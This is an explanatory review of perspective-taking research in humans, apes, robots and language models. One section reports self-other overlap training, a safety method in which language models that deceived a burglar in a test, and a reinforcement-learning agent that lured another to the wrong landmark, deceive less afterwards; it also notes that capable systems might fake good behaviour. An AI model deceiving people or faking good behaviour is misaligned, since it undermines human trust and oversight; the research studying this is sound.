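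The same doubt applies to the egocentric results. *Does altercentric interference rely on mentalizing?* (2018) replaced response times with a number line, on which people marked how many dots they or the avatar saw. Their answers drifted towards the other view's number, in both egocentric and altercentric errors, with arrows as well as avatars. An arrow has no view, so the task measures, at least in part, a conflict between two numbers.

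Children aged 6 to 11 and adults showed no altercentric interference in a Level 2 version of the task, although they could judge the other view when asked. Samson's account predicts this, since the fast process is supposed to cover only whether someone sees a thing. The attention account also predicts it, because looking towards the side of the room that someone faces doesn't reveal that a numeral the participant sees as a 9 looks like a 6 to her.

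The dispute is still open, and nothing published in 2026 seems to have settled it. *Visual perspective taking is not automatic in a simplified Dot task* (2022) tested schoolchildren, adults and children who had recently gained their sight, and concluded against automatic perspective taking. In November 2025, Blech, Lembcke and colleagues, in *Level-1-visual perspective taking for human and robot avatars*, still described researchers as divided over whether the effect is social. They compared human with robot avatars, reasoning that people who are really tracking minds should be more affected by the human. Even a clear difference would be consistent with the attention account, because a human face may direct attention more strongly than a robot's. On present evidence, a delay in the dot task is a poor reason to conclude that someone has represented what another person sees.

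### The right temporo-parietal junction

Brain activity is also hard to interpret. The area that comes up most often in this research is the right temporo-parietal junction, behind and above the right ear. Prunty and colleagues cite imaging evidence that Level 2 tasks activate it and Level 1 tasks don't, and describe it as helping to distinguish self from other, suppress one's own view and attribute mental states. This fits the idea that Level 1 needs only a line of sight, while Level 2 requires setting one's own view aside. But the same region becomes active when attention shifts to something unexpected, even with no other person involved, so its activity alone doesn't show that someone is separating two views. Researchers have scanned people doing the dot task with avatars and arrows, but disagree about whether the results show mindreading or can be explained by attention alone.

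### Do adults start from their own view?

Adults make fewer egocentric errors than children. This might be because adults no longer start from their own view, or because they still start there but correct it better. In 2004, Nicholas Epley and his colleagues tried to find out which by having children and adults follow requests from someone who couldn't see some of the objects the participants could see.

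*Shared social groups or shared experiences?* (Anderson, Liberman and Martin, 2023) describes a study by Epley's group in which adults and children aged 4 to 12 were equally likely to look first at an object that only they could see. The adults were better at then choosing an object that both people could see. Epley's group concluded that adults begin as egocentrically as children but differ in how quickly and reliably they correct themselves.

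Findings from Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004) also support the idea that correction takes effort. In *Perspective taking as egocentric anchoring and adjustment*, they propose that people start from their own view and adjust it step by step until the result seems plausible. Their participants took longer to say that someone else would perceive a thing differently than to say that the person would perceive it the same way. Egocentric bias grew when participants had to hurry and shrank when they had an incentive to be accurate, as would be expected if people who stop adjusting early end up too close to their own view.

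In *Egocentrism and Automatic Perspective Taking in Children and Adults*, Surtees and Apperly (2012) gave the same task to 136 children aged 6 to 10 and adults. Performance improved with age, but the extra difficulty of judging a view that differed from one's own did not shrink.

Some evidence, however, goes against the idea that people start from their own view before considering another person's. Nadig and Sedivy (2002), in *Evidence of Perspective-Taking Constraints in Children's On-Line Reference Resolution*, found that five- and six-year-olds took account of what their partner could see while still interpreting the request. Adults in a similar experiment also quickly focused on the objects that both people could see. In three experiments that tracked computer mouse movements, young adults showed no egocentric bias when they reported someone else's false belief.

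Part of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of objects. Anderson and colleagues note that experimenters often make the hidden object the best match for the request. If Karl asks for the small block and the smallest one is hidden from him, Nora may look at it first because it best fits the word "small". An object that fitted no better than the others might not attract her so strongly. A first look at the hidden object is therefore weaker evidence of an egocentric starting point than it seems, but it does show that the hidden block competes for her attention even when she knows what Karl sees.

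How well people keep their own view apart from another person's also depends on whether they expect the two to differ. Adults make more errors with a friend than with a stranger, apparently because they assume that a friend shares their view. Anderson and colleagues found that children of four to six likewise made more perspective-taking errors with a parent or other close caregiver than with an experimenter they had just met. Similarity alone didn't seem to have this effect, since it made no difference whether a new partner came from the same city and knew the same television programme or came from another country. Samuel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *How to eliminate (and even reverse) egocentric bias in perspective taking*, suggest that the bias may fade as people get used to adopting different viewpoints. If so, starting from one's own view is a habit that people can change rather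 than a fixed first stage of all perspective taking.

### Infants and the other person's view

Results from infants are hard to explain if people start from their own view. In some nonverbal experiments, infants as young as six months seem to expect an agent to act on outdated information, even though the infants themselves have seen the change. Yet infants are very bad at suppressing anything, and three-year-olds often fail when asked about a similar situation in words.

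Victoria Southgate (2020) proposed that young infants have little of their own view to suppress. She suggested that they remember best the events that other people are attending to, and that they lack the sense of self that would make their own experience compete with the other person's. On this account, when an object moves while the other person isn't looking, the infant remembers the earlier location, which they both saw, better than the later one.

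Southgate's account goes further than altercentric interference. It holds that the other person's view replaces the infant's own, so there aren't two views to keep apart. An infant could then expect an adult to search in the wrong place because the infant also thinks the object is there. In the story about Maxi, such a child would correctly say where he will look for the chocolate but would fail the control question about where it really is.

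The hypothesis therefore predicts that infants will misremember where an object is if someone else did not see it move. *An initial but receding altercentric bias in preverbal infants' memory* (Manea, Kampis and colleagues, 2023) tested this with animations. A conveyor belt carried a ball behind one screen while a female agent watched. Curtains then closed in front of her, and the belt carried the ball behind a second screen. Finally, one of the screens dropped to reveal nothing behind it. Infants tend to look longer at what surprises them, so an infant who remembers the last move should look longer when the second screen drops than when the first does.

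Eight-month-olds did the opposite, looking longer when the first hiding place was empty, as if they had expected the ball to be where the agent had last seen it. Manea and colleagues ran this condition twice, with 64 eight-month-olds in all. Twelve-month-olds did not show the effect.

The control conditions weaken this result. With no agent present, eight-month-olds seemed to remember where the conveyor belt had last taken the ball, but the evidence was marginal. The estimated effect on their first look was 0.22 on a logarithmic scale, with an 89% credible interval from 0.001 to 0.442, and their total looking time showed no clear effect. When the agent watched both moves, infants should have remembered the second hiding place particularly well, but they showed no memory of it.

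Tebbe, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in *Altercentric Memory Error at 9 Months*, point out this last problem and instead measured the size of infants' pupils, which widen with surprise and mental effort. An object again moved from one hiding place to another, with or without the agent seeing it, but this time it reappeared from either the second hiding place, where it really was, or the first. When the agent had missed the move, the 97 nine-month-olds reacted as if they expected the object in the first hiding place, whereas the 79 18-month-olds seemed to remember where it really was.

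Two methods have found the same memory error at about the same age, which makes the finding more credible. The error's disappearance also roughly fits Southgate's prediction, since infants begin to recognise themselves in mirrors at around 18 months, though Manea's 12-month-olds had already stopped making it.

The evidence linking the memory error to predicting other people's actions is weaker. Tebbe and colleagues also showed the infants scenes in which the agent reached for one of the hiding places. If the error helped infants predict actions, those who made it should have been better at anticipating where an agent with a false belief would reach, but they weren't. Tebbe and colleagues suggest that the error may still be useful, because infants who can't yet do much for themselves learn a great deal by attending to what others attend to. But it doesn't yet explain how infants seem to pass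 tests of false belief.

Infants are still affected by other people's views after the bias has gone. Manea and colleagues describe an experiment in which 14-month-olds who had reason to think a box was empty searched it for longer if another person had reason to think a ball was still inside. This looks more like interference, with both views present. In *An evolutionary perspective on altercentrism*, Burkart and Southgate (2025) argue that other people's perspectives influence children's thinking from an early age, and ask whether this way of thinking is older than our species. A critic of the hypothesis accepts that infants needn't start out egocentric, but argues that they aren't mainly altercentric either, and that the situation determines which view dominates.

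## Keeping two viewpoints apart inside a machine

People hold both viewpoints in one mind, where the two can interfere. A robot's designers can avoid this by giving the robot a separate record of the world for each person it deals with. A neural network has no such division unless training produces one. Researchers can find out whether it has only by examining the network's internal activity or looking for characteristic mistakes.

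### A separate world model for each person

The humanoid robot Leonardo, from the MIT Media Lab, is an early example of the first approach. *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues, 2006) describes software that first builds records of what the robot itself perceives. Cameras supply observations such as "red button here" or "light here". The software checks each observation for features like colour, shape and position, then merges observations that seem to come from the same object. In one example, three observations of buttons and two of lights become three records: a red button that is on, a green one that is off and a blue one that is on. Each record includes a history, so the robot keeps information about an object after losing sight of it.

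To model what a person believes, the robot runs a second copy of this software on different input. If O is the set of the robot's observations, the second copy receives

O′ = {P(o) : o is in O and V(o) = 1}

V(o) is 1 if the person can see the thing observed, and 0 otherwise. The robot calculates this from a cone extending in the direction the person is facing and from known barriers. P converts positions from the robot's frame of reference to the person's. The two copies therefore work the same way, but the second never receives anything that the robot calculates is out of the person's sight.

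Breazeal's team illustrates this with a button that changes while the person can't see it.

| Event | Robot's record | Robot's model of the person |
|---|---|---|
| Both see that the button is on | On | On |
| The button moves behind a barrier that hides it from the person | On | On |
| The button turns off | Off | On |

At the last step V is 0, so the second copy keeps the old value. Because both records have the same format, the robot can compare them and find that the person is wrong about the button. If the robot kept only its own records and labelled each one as visible or invisible to the person, the labels would show that the person can't see the button, but not that they still think it is on.

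Leonardo uses the comparison to learn from imperfect teachers. Suppose a woman wants to teach the robot to switch on every button, but a barrier hides one of them from her. She switches on the others and says she has finished. One button is still off in the robot's own record, which suggests that the goal is to switch on only some of them, but every button is on in its model of her beliefs. The robot takes a snapshot of both records before and after each action and works out a possible goal from the changes in each. It can therefore consider the goal that fits her beliefs, which is to switch on every button.

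*An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots* (Breazeal, Gray and Berlin, 2009) tested a later version on tasks adapted from false-belief tests and compared its results with those of people given the same tasks. Other robots have also kept a separate set of facts for each person, and by 2012 one of them had reproduced the classic false-belief experiment.

Passing such a test means less for these robots than for a child. The designers wrote the rule that unseen events leave a person's beliefs unchanged, so the test mainly checks whether the robot's perception is good enough for the rule to work. They also made perception easier, for example by putting reflective markers on people and objects.

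The design has two weaknesses that a false-belief test is unlikely to reveal. First, O′ contains only things the robot itself has observed, so it can represent a person who has missed something but not one who has seen something the robot missed. Second, the separation depends entirely on V. If the robot wrongly judges that the person saw the button turn off, it updates both records, and nothing indicates that they should differ.

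### Predicting the seeker's view

Breazeal's team programmed the visibility check and the change of viewpoint by hand. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) had a robot learn both while playing hide-and-seek. Two small wheeled robots move around a board 1.2 metres square with three obstacles. The seeker follows a fixed program. It drives towards the hider when the hider is in view, goes to the hider's last known position when it isn't, and then explores.

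Before moving, the hider predicts what the seeker would see at various future moments if the hider took a particular route. The prediction is an overhead map that shows where the seeker will be and which areas will be out of its sight. A neural network produces this map from the hider's own current map and a drawing of the planned route. A second network uses the predicted map to estimate whether the seeker will have caught the hider. The hider repeats this for a grid of 121 possible destinations and picks a safe one.

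In simulation, the second network's forecasts were correct in 88.45% of 1,000 new cases. Accuracy was 76.61% when the first network predicted the hider's own future view instead, and 76.40% when a single network predicted capture without producing a view. With the physical robots, the full system's accuracy was 88.39%. These figures measure forecast accuracy, not how often the hider escaped.

The improvement of about 12 percentage points shows that predicting something about the seeker helps, but it doesn't show that the benefit comes from predicting the seeker's *view*. A robot's map always includes its own position, but includes the other robot only when that robot is in sight. So the hider's prediction of the seeker's map always contains the seeker's location, which the hider's own map often lacks. Predicting only this location might have worked just as well.

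Chen's team also gave the network the seeker's true view as the correct answer during training. The network had to learn what this particular seeker would do and see, but not that the seeker had a separate view. The team acknowledges that a seeker whose behaviour changes would be a further challenge.

### Reading two beliefs from a language model

Language models get no instruction to represent somebody else's view. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for signs that a small model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, does so anyway. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed each version with a statement about which milk was in the pitcher. They labelled the statement true or false according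 to Noor, and again according to an "oracle" who knows everything in the story.

They then trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that move information between words. Many heads carried enough information to recover the oracle's answer. Probes on most heads predicted the character's answer no better than chance, but a few in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. As with Labash's grid-world agents, this means the network had already combined two facts, here the statement about the milk and what Noor saw.

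Zhu's team treats the oracle's answer as the model's own belief. That is a generous interpretation, since the probe only recovers whether a statement is true in the story.

Successful probes also don't show that the model uses the information. Suppose one unit in a network registers whether Karl can see a block, but no later unit receives its signal. A probe could read this information perfectly, yet erasing the unit wouldn't change the network's answers. Researchers have to change the information and see whether the answers change to find out whether the model uses it.

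Zhu's team shifted the activity of selected attention heads in particular directions while the model answered two-choice questions about characters' beliefs.

| Direction of the push | Correct, true belief | Correct, false belief | Correct on both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| "True for the character" | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from "true for the oracle" | 84% | 49% | 41% |
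| "True for the character, false for the oracle" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

Pushing the model along the direction that a probe had found for the character's belief had almost no effect by itself. Zhu's team suggests that a stronger signal for the oracle's belief overwhelmed it. Alternatively, later parts of the model may not use that direction. Pushing towards a difference between the two beliefs had a much larger effect, which is evidence that the direction for this difference can influence the model's answers.

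The result is weaker evidence that the push improved the model's ability to keep the beliefs apart. In a second model, DeepSeek-7B, the same kind of push raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories on which the model got both versions right rose only from 37% to 38%. The push seems mostly to have made DeepSeek more likely to answer that a character was mistaken, whether or not she was. In Mistral, that share nearly doubled, so a general tendency to give that answer doesn't explain the whole effect.

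A more recent study of a different distinction shows that probes can mislead. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) compares models trained to give wrong answers with honest versions. In most of the models tested, a linear classifier could easily distinguish the two by their internal activity. But training on unrelated data also left a fairly strong signature, the direction the classifier found didn't carry over to paraphrased questions, and pushing activity along that direction had no reliable effect on the output. The classifier may have been detecting extra training rather than dishonesty.

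### Linking characters to what they saw

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) reports a more precise causal test of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using short stories in which two characters each fill a container. A language model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it has a list of numbers for every word or punctuation mark. The researchers ran the model on two stories, copied some of these numbers from the second run into the first, and checked how the answer changed.

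Suppose that in the first story Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. When asked what Carla believes the cup contains, the model answers "coffee". In the second story Carla goes first and fills the cup with tea, so the answer is "tea". The researchers took the numbers the model had computed in the second run at the colon just before the answer, and copied them into the first run. When they copied them after layer 56, the first run gave the second run's answer, here "tea", in all 80 cases of this kind, so the model had already retrieved the word by then.

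When the researchers copied the numbers from a layer between 34 and 52, the first run produced "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At this stage the model holds something like "the first drink" rather than a particular word, and the first drink is beer in the first story and tea in the second. The researchers had predicted this specific wrong answer from a theory of how the model works, which makes the result much stronger evidence than a successful probe.

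According to that theory, the model labels each character, container and drink as first or second. It copies the labels for the character and the container to the place where the drink appears. When a question mentions Carla and the cup, the model finds the drink with matching labels, retrieves that drink's label, and uses it to fetch the drink's name. Prakash's team calls each retrieval a "lookback".

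The model needs another lookback when one character can watch the other. If Bob has not seen what Carla did, the right answer to a question about what he believes is in her cup is "unknown". Prakash's team copied activations from a story that says Bob can see Carla into one that says he can't. Copying them at the sentence about visibility changed the answer to the name of the drink, but only between layers 10 and 23. Copying them at the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, the researchers had to change both places at once. This suggests that the model creates a label for "Bob can see Carla", keeps one copy with the sentence and another with the question, and matches them between layers 24 and 31. What it retrieves by matching them is less clear.

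Unlike Leonardo, Llama seems to store the story once, with labels, and use them to select what Bob knows when a question requires it. The evidence doesn't suggest that it maintains a complete second model of the world for Bob. Keeping views apart then depends largely on retrieving the right item, and a mistake in matching labels could give Bob information that only Carla has.

The researchers selected cases that the model answered correctly, so their results explain its successes better than its failures. The stories are also very simple and state who can see whom. In the template, a character either knows what a container holds or doesn't, so no character has a false belief about it. However, Prakash's team reports that the mechanism also appears with BigToM, the collection that includes Noor's story, and in two other models.

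### Losing hold of one's own viewpoint

Unlike the model reading about Bob and Carla, a robot that works from a camera is in the scene with other people and has to choose actions that fit its own position. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *EgoGapBench*, tested whether vision-language models can do this. They told the model to imagine that it was physically present and seeing the scene with its own eyes, then asked what it should do next.

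One photograph shows a baseball game from behind home plate. The correct option is to lean forward and judge the pitch, as the umpire would. Two wrong options are to hold the bat ready like the batter and to crouch with a glove like the catcher. Jung's team built these options from roles that only one person can fill at a time, so copying someone else is clearly a mistake. About two fifths of the questions have an extra wrong option that fits the activity but is impossible from the camera's position, such as fielding the ball deep in the grass.

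The benchmark has 1,000 questions based on 440 photographs. In the table, "active" means the correct option is to do something, and "passive" means it is to watch, listen or wait. The last column gives the share of four-option questions on which the model chose a visible person's action.

| | All questions | Active | Passive | Copied another person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 94.5% | 93.2% | 97.1% | 3.9% |
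| GPT-5.4, medium reasoning | 66.1% | 50.9% | 94.3% | 21.5% |
| Gemma 4 | 51.7% | 34.0% | 84.6% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, low reasoning | 39.2% | 27.8% | 60.3% | 58.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.0% | 20.0% | 45.7% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 26.7% | 12.9% | 52.3% | 73.0% |
| Guessing | 30.2% | 30.1% | 30.2% | 50.0% |

The human score comes from one person who answered 200 questions. Jung's team didn't test any GPT-6 models, so the results don't show how well the best models of late 2026 would do.

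These errors look like an extreme version of altercentric interference, in which the other person's role replaces the model's own instead of only slowing the model down. But a model may also choose the batter's action because that option best describes the photograph, since vision-language models often have to match text to pictures. Some models did much better when Jung's team explicitly told them not to choose an action that another person was performing. Gemma 4 rose to 70.6% and Qwen3.5-9B to 57.1%, so part of the problem was probably how they had understood the task.

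That instruction also makes it easier for a model to pass the test without any sense of its own position. On the three-option questions, both wrong answers are actions of visible people, so a model can find the right answer by ruling those out. The four-option questions are more informative because ruling out visible people's actions still leaves one wrong answer alongside the right one.

Training on similar questions seems to have taught Qwen3.5-9B to rule out answers that copied another agent's action. Its overall score rose from 29.0% to 75.2%, and on four-option questions the share of copied actions fell from 69.4% to 14.9%. But the share of actions that were impossible from its position rose from 6.3% to 23.0%. Among the answers that didn't copy another agent, about 79% were right before training and 73% after. This comparison is rough because it involves different questions before and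 after, but it gives no sign that the model got better at working out where it was.

All five models that Jung's team trained on ordinary first-person video and images lost accuracy, with Gemma 4 falling from 51.7% to 18.4%. Their scores on a separate test of understanding first-person scenes barely changed. First-person footage often shows the camera wearer's hands, and the researchers suggest that models learn to identify actions from those hands. EgoGapBench shows other people's actions but not the camera wearer's hands.

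### Making self and other more alike

A model that confuses itself with others makes mistakes, but one line of safety research deliberately reduces the difference in how a model represents itself and others. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) start from the idea that deceiving someone requires treating that person differently from oneself. They cite studies in which unusually altruistic people's brains responded more similarly to their own distress and to other people's. Their method, self-other overlap training, tries to produce a comparable overlap in a neural network.

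The researchers give a language model pairs of prompts. One says that the model wants to steal an item and asks which room it would suggest to itself. The other says that Bob wants to steal the item and asks which room the model would suggest to Bob. Training then reduces

loss = average of (self activity − other activity)²

where the average runs over the outputs of one attention layer. Nothing in this formula rewards a truthful answer. It only makes the model process the two prompts more similarly.

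In the test, the model shares a house with Bob, a burglar. One room contains a cheap item and the other an expensive one, and only the model knows which is which. Both want the expensive item. If Bob asks where it is and the model names the room with the cheap item, that counts as deception. In a separate test, labeled "Perspectives" in the table, the model and Bob have seen the same object in different places, and the model has to say where Bob thinks it is.

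| Model | Deception before | Deception after | Perspectives before | Perspectives after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 73.6% | 17.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 9.4% | 100% | 100% |
| CalmeRys-78B | 100% | 2.7% | 100% | 95.2% |

The training clearly did more than asking the models to be honest, which had almost no effect. Its effect also carried over to some new scenarios. In a treasure hunt, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the two larger models, but Mistral still deceived Bob 99.7% of the time.

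The models mostly kept the ability to tell their own view from Bob's, at least in this test. The evidence is limited because all three started with perfect scores, and a test that easy can miss a moderate decline. The largest model did lose some accuracy. Carauleanu's team concludes that useful distinctions survived, and proposes adding a term to the loss function in future language-model experiments to protect those distinctions.

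It is less clear that the models became honest in general. In the burglar scenario, the honest answer is always the room with the expensive item, which is also the room the model would suggest to itself. A model that learned to name that room no matter who asks would therefore score perfectly. A useful control would be a visitor who wants the cheap item. An honest model should name the other room, but a model that treated the visitor's wishes as its own might not.

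The team's reinforcement-learning experiment raises a similar doubt. A blue agent knows which of two landmarks is the goal, and a red agent that doesn't know follows the blue one. The blue agent originally earned rewards for luring the red one to the wrong landmark. The researchers then trained the blue agent's network to have similar activity whether or not the red agent was within range, with a second term that kept its movements close to the original ones. Afterwards, the blue agent behaved much more like one that had never had a reason to deceive. But an agent will deceive less if it just takes less notice of the other agent, and it would also be worse at helping when help depends on where the other agent is.

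Critics make the same point about assistants, which need to keep a user's wishes distinct from their own. When a person wants coffee, the assistant should bring it to that person, not get one for itself. Some also doubt that the effect would last in a more capable system, which would know that it isn't the user and might work around what it had learned. Supporters reply that training only on outward behaviour can't be trusted once a system can fake good behaviour, so methods that change its internal activity are worth pursuing. Carauleanu's team lists tests on models trained to conceal their intentions as future work.

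## From what another saw to what it knows and believes

People usually go on believing that an object is where they last saw it. This gives a simple rule for working out an agent's belief about where something is. When the agent sees the object, its believed location becomes the true one. Otherwise the old belief stays. In symbols,

b(t) = x(t) if v(t) = 1

b(t) = b(t − 1) if v(t) = 0

Here x(t) is the object's true location at time t, b(t) is where the agent believes it is, and v(t) is 1 if the agent can see the object and 0 otherwise. The robot Leonardo's model of a person follows the same rule.

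Suppose Nora has a coin and three boxes, and Karl goes in and out of the room.

| Event | Coin is in | Karl believes it is in | Karl's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nora puts the coin in box 1 while Karl is out | 1 | No belief | Ignorance |
| Karl comes in and sees the coin in its box | 1 | 1 | Knowledge |
| Karl leaves and Nora moves the coin to box 2 | 2 | 1 | False belief |
| Nora moves the coin back to box 1 | 1 | 1 | True belief by luck |

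At the end Karl is right about the coin, but most philosophers would say he doesn't know where it is, because he would believe the same thing if Nora had left it in box 2. They call this a Gettier case, after Edmund Gettier, who made such examples famous.

The rule is incomplete. If Karl believes the coin is in box 1 and looks there while it is in box 2, he doesn't see the coin, so v is 0 and the rule leaves his belief unchanged, though in reality he would give it up. A fuller version would treat an empty box as evidence and account for what people hear, infer and forget. Most experiments avoid these complications by stopping before the agent has a chance to look.

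Nora could also manage with a simpler record. She already knows where the coin is, so she could add a tag for whether Karl knows too. The tag goes on when he sees the coin and off when the coin moves without his seeing it. The tag has two settings however many boxes there are. A record of Karl's belief needs one setting for each box and one for "no belief", or four settings for three boxes and eleven for ten.

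The tag works as well as the full record when Karl knows where the coin is or has no idea where it is. But after Nora moves the coin to box 2, the tag shows only that Karl doesn't know where it is, so Nora can't predict which box he will open. Moving the coin back doesn't help, because Karl still hasn't seen anything new. With the full record, she can predict that he will open box 1 in both cases. Experimenters therefore need cases like these to find out whether an animal or a machine tracks beliefs or only knowledge.

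### What chimpanzees remember about their rivals

In 2001, Hare and colleagues adapted competitive feeding to test whether chimpanzees remember what a rival has seen. They put one piece of food on the subordinate chimpanzee's side of one of two barriers, so the dominant chimpanzee couldn't see it when the competition began. On some trials the dominant had watched the hiding from under its door, and on others the door had been shut. In another condition, the dominant saw the food go behind one barrier, and the experimenter then moved it to the other while the dominant's door was shut. The subordinate saw everything, including whether the dominant was watching.

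Subordinates got more of the food when the dominant had missed either the hiding or the move (p < 0.01 for both). When the dominant knew where the food was, most subordinates sometimes stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds allowed, looking across at the dominant's closed door. They can't just have been intimidated by a dominant that had watched the food, because they still went for the food when the dominant had watched the original hiding but missed the move.

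Subordinates also remembered which rival had seen the food. In another experiment, one dominant watched the experimenters hide the food. The experimenters then either kept that dominant as the competitor or replaced it with one that had seen nothing. Subordinates got more of the food when they faced the replacement.

Subordinate chimpanzees failed a harder version with two pieces of food, only one of which the dominant knew about. Hare's team points out that dominants had started to follow subordinates to whichever barrier they approached, on 34% of trials, so the subordinates' choice hardly mattered. This is plausible, but the team also acknowledges that keeping track of what a rival has seen of two items may be too hard for chimpanzees.

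Chimpanzees could behave this way without understanding false belief, because a subordinate that treats a misled rival as merely ignorant will also go for the food. Hare's team suggests that chimpanzees may mentally "rewind the tape" and act as if the rival were now watching the food being hidden.

A chimpanzee might also follow a simpler rule and avoid food wherever it has seen a dominant look at it. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008), in *Chimpanzees know what others know, but not what they believe*, tested this with a game in which two chimpanzees took turns choosing from three cups. Two cups held food. The subject had seen both pieces go in, but the competitor had seen only one. If the competitor chose first, out of the subject's view, it had probably taken the piece it knew about, so the subject should choose the other. If the subject chose first, it had no such reason to avoid the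 piece the competitor had seen. Under the simpler rule, the subject would avoid that piece either way.

The ten chimpanzees preferred the piece the competitor did not know about only when they chose second, and the difference between the two conditions was significant (p = 0.007) but small. Their individual scores show that they took this piece on 62 of 120 trials when they chose second and on 57 of 120 when they chose first, or 59% and 50% excluding choices of the empty cup. Six-year-old children who chose second took the unknown piece about 70% of the time.

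Kaminski and colleagues then used the game to test false belief. Both players saw a good piece of food go into a cup. The experimenter then lifted it out and either put it back or moved it to a different cup, with or without the competitor watching. The competitor chose first. The subject could then try the cup where it had last seen the good food, or settle for a worse piece that was always available. A competitor that had missed a move should go to the wrong cup and leave the good food behind, while one that had only missed the food being lifted and put back should still find it.

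The eight chimpanzees chose the good cup more often when the competitor hadn't watched (p = 0.006), but it made no difference whether the food had been moved to a different cup or put back in the same one. Six-year-olds did distinguish these two cases (p = 0.027). The chimpanzees' choices are what one would expect from an animal that tracks only whether its rival knows where the food is. But three-year-olds completely ignored what the competitor had seen, even though in easier tests much younger children take account of what others have witnessed. The game is evidently demanding, so failing it is weak evidence that an animal can't represent beliefs.

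### Apes that look in the right place

Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2016) used a less demanding method in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs*. They recorded the eye movements of chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans watching short films. In one, a person in an ape costume hid in one of two haystacks while an actor watched. The actor went away, the costumed figure left the scene, and the actor came back to look for it. Most of the apes that looked at either haystack in anticipation looked first at the one where the actor had last seen the figure hide.

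The figure was in neither haystack by then, so the apes weren't just looking at its real location. Tracking only whether the actor knew where the figure was can't explain the result either, because that wouldn't lead the apes to expect him to search one haystack rather than the other. But the apes may have relied on a rule that agents go back to where they last saw something, without attributing a belief to the actor. A later version of the test addressed this possibility with a screen whose properties the apes had learned from their own experience.

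Chimpanzees may therefore do better when they only have to look than when they have to choose. Researchers have reported a similar pattern in young children, but the evidence for belief tracking in apes would then depend heavily on where the apes look in the few seconds before an actor moves.

There is firmer evidence that apes act on another's ignorance. Townrow and Krupenye (2025), in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*, had a person hide a treat under one of several cups while a partner could or couldn't see. If the partner found the treat, he gave it to the bonobo. The three bonobos pointed to the right cup more often, and sooner, when he hadn't seen it hidden. The task was cooperative, so apes' sensitivity to what others know isn't limited to competition, at least in bonobos that have grown up around people. But the task only required the bonobos to recognise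 that their partner didn't know where the treat was, not that he had a mistaken belief about it.

### How well the infant evidence has held up

Krupenye's team used a method from research on infants. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the experiment that started much of this research, in which Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) showed 15-month-olds an actor looking for a toy that had moved while she was away. The infants looked longer when she searched where the toy really was than when she searched where she had left it, as if they expected her to act on her outdated belief.

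Two years later, Southgate, Senju and Csibra tested whether 25-month-olds would predict such an action before it happened. *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)* describes the procedure. Children first learned that a light and a sound meant that an agent was about to reach through one of two windows for a ball in the box below. In the test, the agent had a false belief about the ball, and most children looked at the window she would use if she acted on that belief. The study tested only 20 children, ten in each of two conditions, but it became a main piece of evidence that people track others' beliefs from infancy.

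Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out that children could pass some of these tests without understanding belief, by tracking only what others know or don't know. *Do young children track other's beliefs, or merely their perceptual access?* raises a similar concern about a "seeing = knowing" rule. A child using this rule might expect anyone who didn't see the object move to look in the wrong box. If there are only two boxes, the wrong one is the empty one, where a person with a false belief would also look. Adding a third box, or moving the object away and back again, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

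The results have also been hard to replicate. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) gave 66 two-year-olds four kinds of nonverbal test and did not replicate the earlier findings from anticipatory looking or tasks in which children interact with an adult. Other laboratories reported failed replications with older children and even adults.

This led researchers from many laboratories to collaborate on ManyBabies 2. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's anticipatory looks distinguish an agent who knows something from one who doesn't, instead of starting with false belief. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that the looks of the 703 adults clearly made this distinction, but those of the 521 toddlers didn't.

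The adults' success shows that the scenes conveyed the difference, and Zimmer reports that toddlers of about the same age do look ahead to an agent's goal in this kind of test. The method as a whole is therefore unlikely to explain the toddlers' failure. Toddlers may still be able to distinguish knowledge from ignorance. Two-year-olds take account of whether an adult was away when a new toy appeared, and in another of Zimmer's studies 27-month-olds responded differently to the words "know" and "think". But if anticipatory looks don't reveal even this distinction in a sample of 521 toddlers, they are weak evidence that toddlers understand false belief. ManyBabies 2 doesn't directly test Onishi and Baillargeon's result, because they measured how long infants looked after an action.

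### Why tracking knowledge may be good enough

Some researchers think apes and monkeys track what others know but never represent beliefs. Their evidence includes Kaminski's experiment and cases like the coin that goes back to its box. Chimpanzees and rhesus macaques don't reliably predict what someone will do in such cases, although they succeed in closely matched ones where the person really knows. In one false-belief experiment, monkeys seemed to find every outcome equally surprising, even when the agent searched a place where the object had never been. The eye-tracking results and a few similar findings support the opposing view.

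Quillien and Taylor-Davies (2026), in *Factive mindreading reflects the optimal use of limited cognitive resources*, ask a different question, which is what an animal with limited mental capacity *should* track. They use a mathematical model in which an observer predicts which of N boxes an actor will open. The model has four variables:

- A is 1 if the actor sees where the item goes at first, and 0 otherwise.
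- B is the box where the item goes at first.
- D is 1 if the item is then reassigned to a random box without the actor's knowledge, and 0 otherwise. The random box may be the original one.
- S is the box where the item ends up.

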